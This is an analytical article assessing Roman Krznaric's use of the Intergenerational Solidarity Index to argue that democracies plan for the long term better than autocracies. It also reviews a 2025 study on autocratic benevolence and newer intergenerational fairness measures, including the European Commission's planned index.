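Krznaric uses the index mainly to argue against the idea that a benign dictator would deal with long-term threats better than elected politicians. He sets out his case in *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less* (openDemocracy, 2020). He thinks the idea is spreading, especially among environmentalists, and quotes James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia theory, who said in 2010 that "it may be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while". The astrophysicist Martin Rees also thought, in *If I ruled the world* (2014), that only "an enlightened despot" could push through the measures this century needs.

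Krznaric accepts that Rees is not calling for a real dictatorship, and points out that Rees belongs to a parliamentary group for future generations. But Rees's reasoning is serious. He complains that politicians put re-election ahead of almost everything, and that India and the United States keep postponing hard choices about infrastructure and the environment. The despot he imagines would spend more on insurance against catastrophes and build up a huge sovereign wealth fund to pay for infrastructure and research.

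Krznaric replies that people who admire benign dictators mention China's investment in renewable energy or Singapore's public housing but forget about Saudi Arabia, Russia and Cambodia. The index lets him look at many more autocracies at once. Russia is an awkward example, however, because it ranks 60th, two places above the United States.

### His comments on particular countries

Krznaric calls Norway "an international carbon drugs dealer" because it exports oil and gas while relying mainly on renewable energy at home. The index's penalty for fossil fuel production is the main reason Norway ranks only 26th.

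Krznaric is less fair to China. He writes that it "doesn't even make it into the top tier", because it ranks 25th and his table stops at 24th. In McQuilkin's full table, China scores 69.8 and Luxembourg, in 24th place, scores 69.9. China ranks ahead of Norway, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. When Krznaric later counts the democracies among the leading countries, he uses the top 25, which includes China.

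Krznaric blames China's rank on its carbon footprint and its low share of renewable energy, and says it burns a lot of fossil fuel per person. The carbon indicator actually measures GDP per hectare of footprint, on which China scores only about 24 out of 100. But its share of clean energy, 10.2%, is close to Germany's 10.7% and higher than Japan's 8.9%. China makes up for its environmental record with an economic average of about 87, compared with 65 for Germany, which has more unequal wealth and saves less.

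Singapore ranks 41st, and Krznaric points to its weak performance on renewable energy. Its renewable share is under 0.5%, but a small, crowded city-state has no big rivers to dam and little room for wind farms. He concludes that China and Singapore are "not as long-term in their public policy as they first appear". On his own index, though, both rank above several of the democracies that admirers of the two countries complain about, and Singapore ranks above the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada.

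### Comparing democracies with autocracies

Krznaric's main argument concerns autocracies in general. He and McQuilkin plotted each country's score on the 2019 index against its score on the Liberal Democracy Index, produced by V-Dem, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem's index scores countries from 0 to 1, based on experts' assessments of free elections, civil liberties, equality before the law and limits on executive power.

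They then divided each index at its midpoint, which sorted the countries into four groups. Krznaric reports that 75% of the 60 democracies count as long-term, but only 37% of the 62 autocracies. These percentages give approximately the following numbers:

| | Long-term | Short-term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Autocracies | 23 | 39 | 62 |
| Total | 68 | 54 | 122 |

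Democracies average 60 points and autocracies 42. Democracies make up 21 of the 25 highest-scoring countries, and autocracies make up 21 of the 25 lowest-scoring. The four autocracies in the top 25 must include China, Vietnam and Belarus, and the fourth is most likely Hungary.

The averages and spread of scores in McQuilkin's table imply a correlation of about 0.5 between being a democracy and scoring well, so whether a country is a democracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance in scores. About a third of the long-term countries are autocracies, although Krznaric describes China as an exception to the rule.

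Exactly 68 countries score above 50.5, the midpoint of the solidarity index's scale from 1 to 100, which implies that Krznaric used it as the dividing line. He doesn't give the dividing line for V-Dem. The same method would put it at 0.5, but a split of 60 to 62 is also close to what he would get by dividing the countries in half, so the cut-off remains uncertain.

### How well the argument holds up

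Krznaric claims that there is no systematic evidence that autocracies do better than democracies on long-term policy. He also makes the stronger claim that more democracy goes with more long-termism. The title of his essay can also be read as a causal claim that making a country more democratic would make it plan further ahead.

The uncertain cut-off does little to weaken either claim. If a stricter line moved ten countries from the democracies to the autocracies, the worst case for Krznaric would be that all ten were long-term countries. Even then, 70% of democracies would be long-term, compared with 46% of autocracies. Moving the line on the solidarity index to 53 would turn nine long-term countries into short-term ones. At least one of the nine, Russia, is not a democracy, but even if all nine were, 60% of democracies would still be long-term.

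Including the missing countries would not make the case for a benign dictator either. The index leaves out Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Venezuela, Syria and the United Arab Emirates, as well as democracies such as Taiwan and Argentina. Even if 50 more autocracies were added and all of them were long-term, the share of autocracies that are long-term would rise only to 65%. Cuba might do well, given its schools and health care, but war-torn Syria probably would not.

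A better objection is to the choice of indicators. The index measures clean energy as a share of the total, so it barely reflects how fast China is building new capacity. Its only measure of education is the number of pupils per primary teacher, and it has no indicator for public housing. A defender of autocracy could fairly reply that the index leaves out much of what people admire about China and Singapore. But some indicators can reward authoritarian policies. China's fertility rate of 1.65 earns it about 80 points out of 100, and the one-child policy probably helped lower that rate.

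The biggest problem for the stronger claim is that Krznaric and McQuilkin don't adjust for income in the comparison. Eighteen of the top 25 countries are in Europe, and 17 of the bottom 25 are in sub-Saharan Africa. These groups differ in many ways besides their political systems, including wealth and history. In his notes on correlations, McQuilkin warns that wealth may help explain why stable states score higher than fragile ones. It may also help explain why democracies score higher.

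Among countries with fairly similar incomes, democracies sometimes score higher than autocracies and sometimes lower. Nepal, a poor democracy, has 77.9 points, while Cambodia, a poor autocracy, has 44.4. But autocratic Vietnam has 70 points and democratic India 50.7, and Ghana, one of Africa's more established democracies, has fewer than Ethiopia or Rwanda. Wealth doesn't guarantee a high score, either. Saudi Arabia has 33.5 points, and would have only about 44 without the penalty for its oil.

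### A study covering six decades

The most useful independent test is *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, by the economists Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025). They build on McQuilkin's approach, discuss Krznaric's comparison and describe their own as close to it in spirit. Their short answer to the title's question is "probably not".

They built a measure of what they call long-term benevolence for more than 100 countries, decade by decade from 1960 to 2019. It combines six ratings by V-Dem's experts. One covers whether public spending goes on public goods or on favours to particular groups, and two cover equal access to good schools and health care. The other three cover whether political leaders give reasons for their decisions, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments. The measure is the first principal component of these ratings, which is the weighted combination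 that captures as much of their variation as possible, in this case about two-thirds.

Democracies did better than autocracies in every decade. Millemaci and colleagues found that democracies led by 0.74 to 1.57 standard deviations after adjusting for factors such as religion, legal tradition, geography and population density. Norway ranked first for 2010–2019, and Singapore was the only autocracy in the top 20.

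Millemaci and colleagues did not control for income, noting that GDP per person could itself be a result of the political system. If democracy makes countries richer, adjusting for income would hide part of democracy's effect. But if wealth makes countries more democratic, leaving income out exaggerates that effect. The pattern remained when the researchers repeated some of their comparisons without 23 mostly rich countries.

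Their averages suggest that wealth still matters quite a lot. Democracies lead autocracies by 2.1 points on health equality and 1.8 on education equality when the rich countries are included, but by 1.5 and 1.1 when they are excluded. This adjustment is crude because the remaining countries also differ greatly in income, but it suggests that the contrast between rich countries and the rest doesn't fully explain the democratic advantage.

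The study also deals more directly with benign dictators than Krznaric's averages do. Millemaci and colleagues found that a larger share of democracies than autocracies exceeded any level of benevolence they chose. They found no sign of a few exceptionally benevolent autocracies, though one might expect some because economic growth varies much more among autocracies than among democracies. They suspect that autocrats who achieve rapid growth usually do so to serve their own interests.

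The ratings about decision-making are an obvious weakness, because respect for counterarguments is nearly part of democracy. Most of the results held when the economists used only the other three ratings, but the reduced measure no longer helped to predict public investment, which had been one of their checks that the original measure was valid. Even the health question asks whether people get enough care to exercise their "basic political rights". V-Dem's experts also supply the ratings of democracy, so any bias they share could affect both sides of the comparison.

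The measure also leaves out the environment, because there are not enough data going back to 1960. It therefore provides little direct information about climate change, the problem that worried Lovelock and Rees.

The benevolence scores rank some countries very differently from McQuilkin's index. Azerbaijan ranks 36th on the 2019 index, above the United Kingdom, but has the fifth-lowest benevolence score for 2010–2019. Bangladesh ranks 43rd on the index but has one of the 20 lowest benevolence scores. The link with democracy appears on both measures, so it is more trustworthy than either measure's ranking of a particular country.

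None of this establishes that democracy causes long-termism. Millemaci and colleagues tried to get closer to a causal estimate using historical influences on democracy, including how suitable a country's farmland is for irrigation and how long its people's ancestors lived under the medieval Church. The method works only if these influences affect benevolence only through democracy. The estimates favoured democracy, but the economists warn that this assumption may be false. Some societies may have conditions that encourage both democracy and good long-term government.

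Krznaric has a good reply to much of this criticism. The benign dictator argument proposes giving up democracy, so its supporters should have to show that autocracies do better, while he only needs to show that they haven't done better. People who give up democracy can't choose which autocracy they get. On his figures, they are more likely to get one that governs for the short term, and they might not be able to vote it out. He also argues that benign dictatorships "don't stay benign for very long". He gives no evidence for this, but Millemaci and colleagues cite research that growth deteriorates as autocratic leaders age.

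The modest claim is well supported. The stronger claim is true of the unadjusted scores and has some independent support, but nobody has yet shown how much of the relationship in the index would remain after properly adjusting for income. The causal interpretation is plausible, but the index can't establish it.

### Reforms and holding governments to account

Krznaric doesn't think existing democracies plan far enough ahead. In Nairobi Law Monthly's *Why we need to reinvent democracy for the long term*, he even calls their short-termism "inherent". This seems to conflict with the 45 long-term democracies in his own analysis, unless he means only that elections encourage politicians to think short-term and that other things can counteract this.

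Krznaric proposes several ways to "design myopia out" of democracies. Governments could appoint commissioners to speak for future generations and hold citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study an issue and make recommendations. He would also move a great deal of power away from central government.

The index provides some support for decentralisation, since McQuilkin found that more decentralised countries tend to score higher. McQuilkin also found that China and Vietnam are much less centralised than other autocracies such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which suggests that local power might help even without free elections. But this is only another correlation, and wealth could explain it as well.

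There is no similar evidence for commissioners or citizens' assemblies. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, but the index gives only one score for the whole United Kingdom. McQuilkin had earlier found that constitutional clauses about future generations made no apparent difference, which is a reason to be careful about official gestures. Krznaric acknowledges that the V-Dem scores he uses measure liberal rather than participatory democracy. Citizens' assemblies are participatory, so his evidence is mostly about a different kind of democracy from the one he wants to build.

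Krznaric also wants people to use the index as "a rigorous standard" for holding governments to account. His example is Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, who had said that "we owe it to future generations to build back better". Krznaric answered that the United Kingdom ranked only 45th and had a very long way to go.

The index was a poor test of Johnson's government. According to Roman Krznaric's page, the 2019 index uses five-year averages, the latest of which end in 2018. Johnson took office in July 2019, so none of the figures covered his time as prime minister. Krznaric mentions yearly scores for 2015 to 2019, but consecutive five-year averages share four years of data, so the scores could be slow to reflect a new government's actions.

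The rank also gives a government little guidance on what to do. Britain's score is low mainly because of the economy, where its average is about 43. The country saves little and has a large current account deficit. A government that saw only the rank might reasonably have decided to plant trees, even though Britain already had full marks for forests.

### Later use of the index

McQuilkin's data page still offers the 2019 index, which predates the pandemic, and he does not appear to have published a newer version. Krznaric's best-known statements about the index date from 2020, and it is unclear how much he has relied on it since, including in his next book, *History for Tomorrow* (2024).

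In a 2020 interview with Five Books, Krznaric said that democracies outperform authoritarian regimes "by a very significant margin". Other people have tended to repeat this stronger claim. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Intergenerational Solidarity Index* (2022) repeats his figures for the top and bottom 25 countries and concludes that democracies outperform autocracies at delivering long-term policy. It also cites the index as evidence that short-termism is not inherent to democracy, which is nearly the opposite of what Krznaric wrote in the *Nairobi Law Monthly*.

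The index reached a wider audience through the European Union's plans for its own measure. In *EU Commission seeks to bridge generation gap with 'fairness index'* (2025), the journalist Eleonora Vasques presents the Intergenerational Solidarity Index as existing research on the subject and reports a "strong correlation" with democracy, but doesn't mention income. In the same article, Glenn Micallef, the European commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness, says that the EU's index would build on existing initiatives but doesn't name McQuilkin's.

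### Newer measures

Most of the newer work compares generations that are alive now. *An index of intergenerational justice* (Galasso, Galeotti and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2018 index among earlier efforts. Its own index compares young adults with older ones in 19 European countries and explicitly leaves out people who are not yet born.

The score for each indicator is the difference between the two age groups divided by the average for all adults. If 20% of young adults, 10% of older people and 15% of all adults were poor, the poverty score would be (20 − 10) / 15 = 0.67. Positive scores favour older people and negative scores favour the young. A score of zero means the groups are equal, even if both are doing badly.

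The first results cover two areas:

| Area | What it includes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive fairness | Poverty, work, wages, access to health care, local pollution | Favours older people in seven countries, including Sweden and Germany, and young adults in six, including Hungary and Greece |
| Social equality | Social contact, leisure, internet access, discrimination, mental health | Favours young adults in all 19 countries |

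Galasso and colleagues average the two areas and find that only Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Belgium still favour older people. They plan to add a third area, political equality, and expect Italy and France to favour older people as well once it is included.

Sweden comes second on McQuilkin's index, but on this one it is among the few countries that favour older people overall. The results are compatible because the two kinds of index measure different things, and a country can invest heavily for the distant future while its young adults have a harder time than its pensioners.

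The St. Gallen Symposium, a Swiss conference for leaders of different generations, helped develop another measure, the NextGen Value Creation Barometer. Unlike McQuilkin's index, it includes innovation and technology. The top 14 countries are mostly small, but the United Kingdom comes seventh, far above its 45th place on the 2019 index. A British government could therefore choose the ranking that suited it, so any single index is a weak way to hold it to account.

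In its *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, published in 2026, the European Commission committed to compiling an Intergenerational Fairness Index. The index will track inequalities in opportunity "across current generations and over time", so it may have more in common with the work of Galasso and colleagues than with McQuilkin's. The Commission plans to report on progress on the whole strategy in early 2028.
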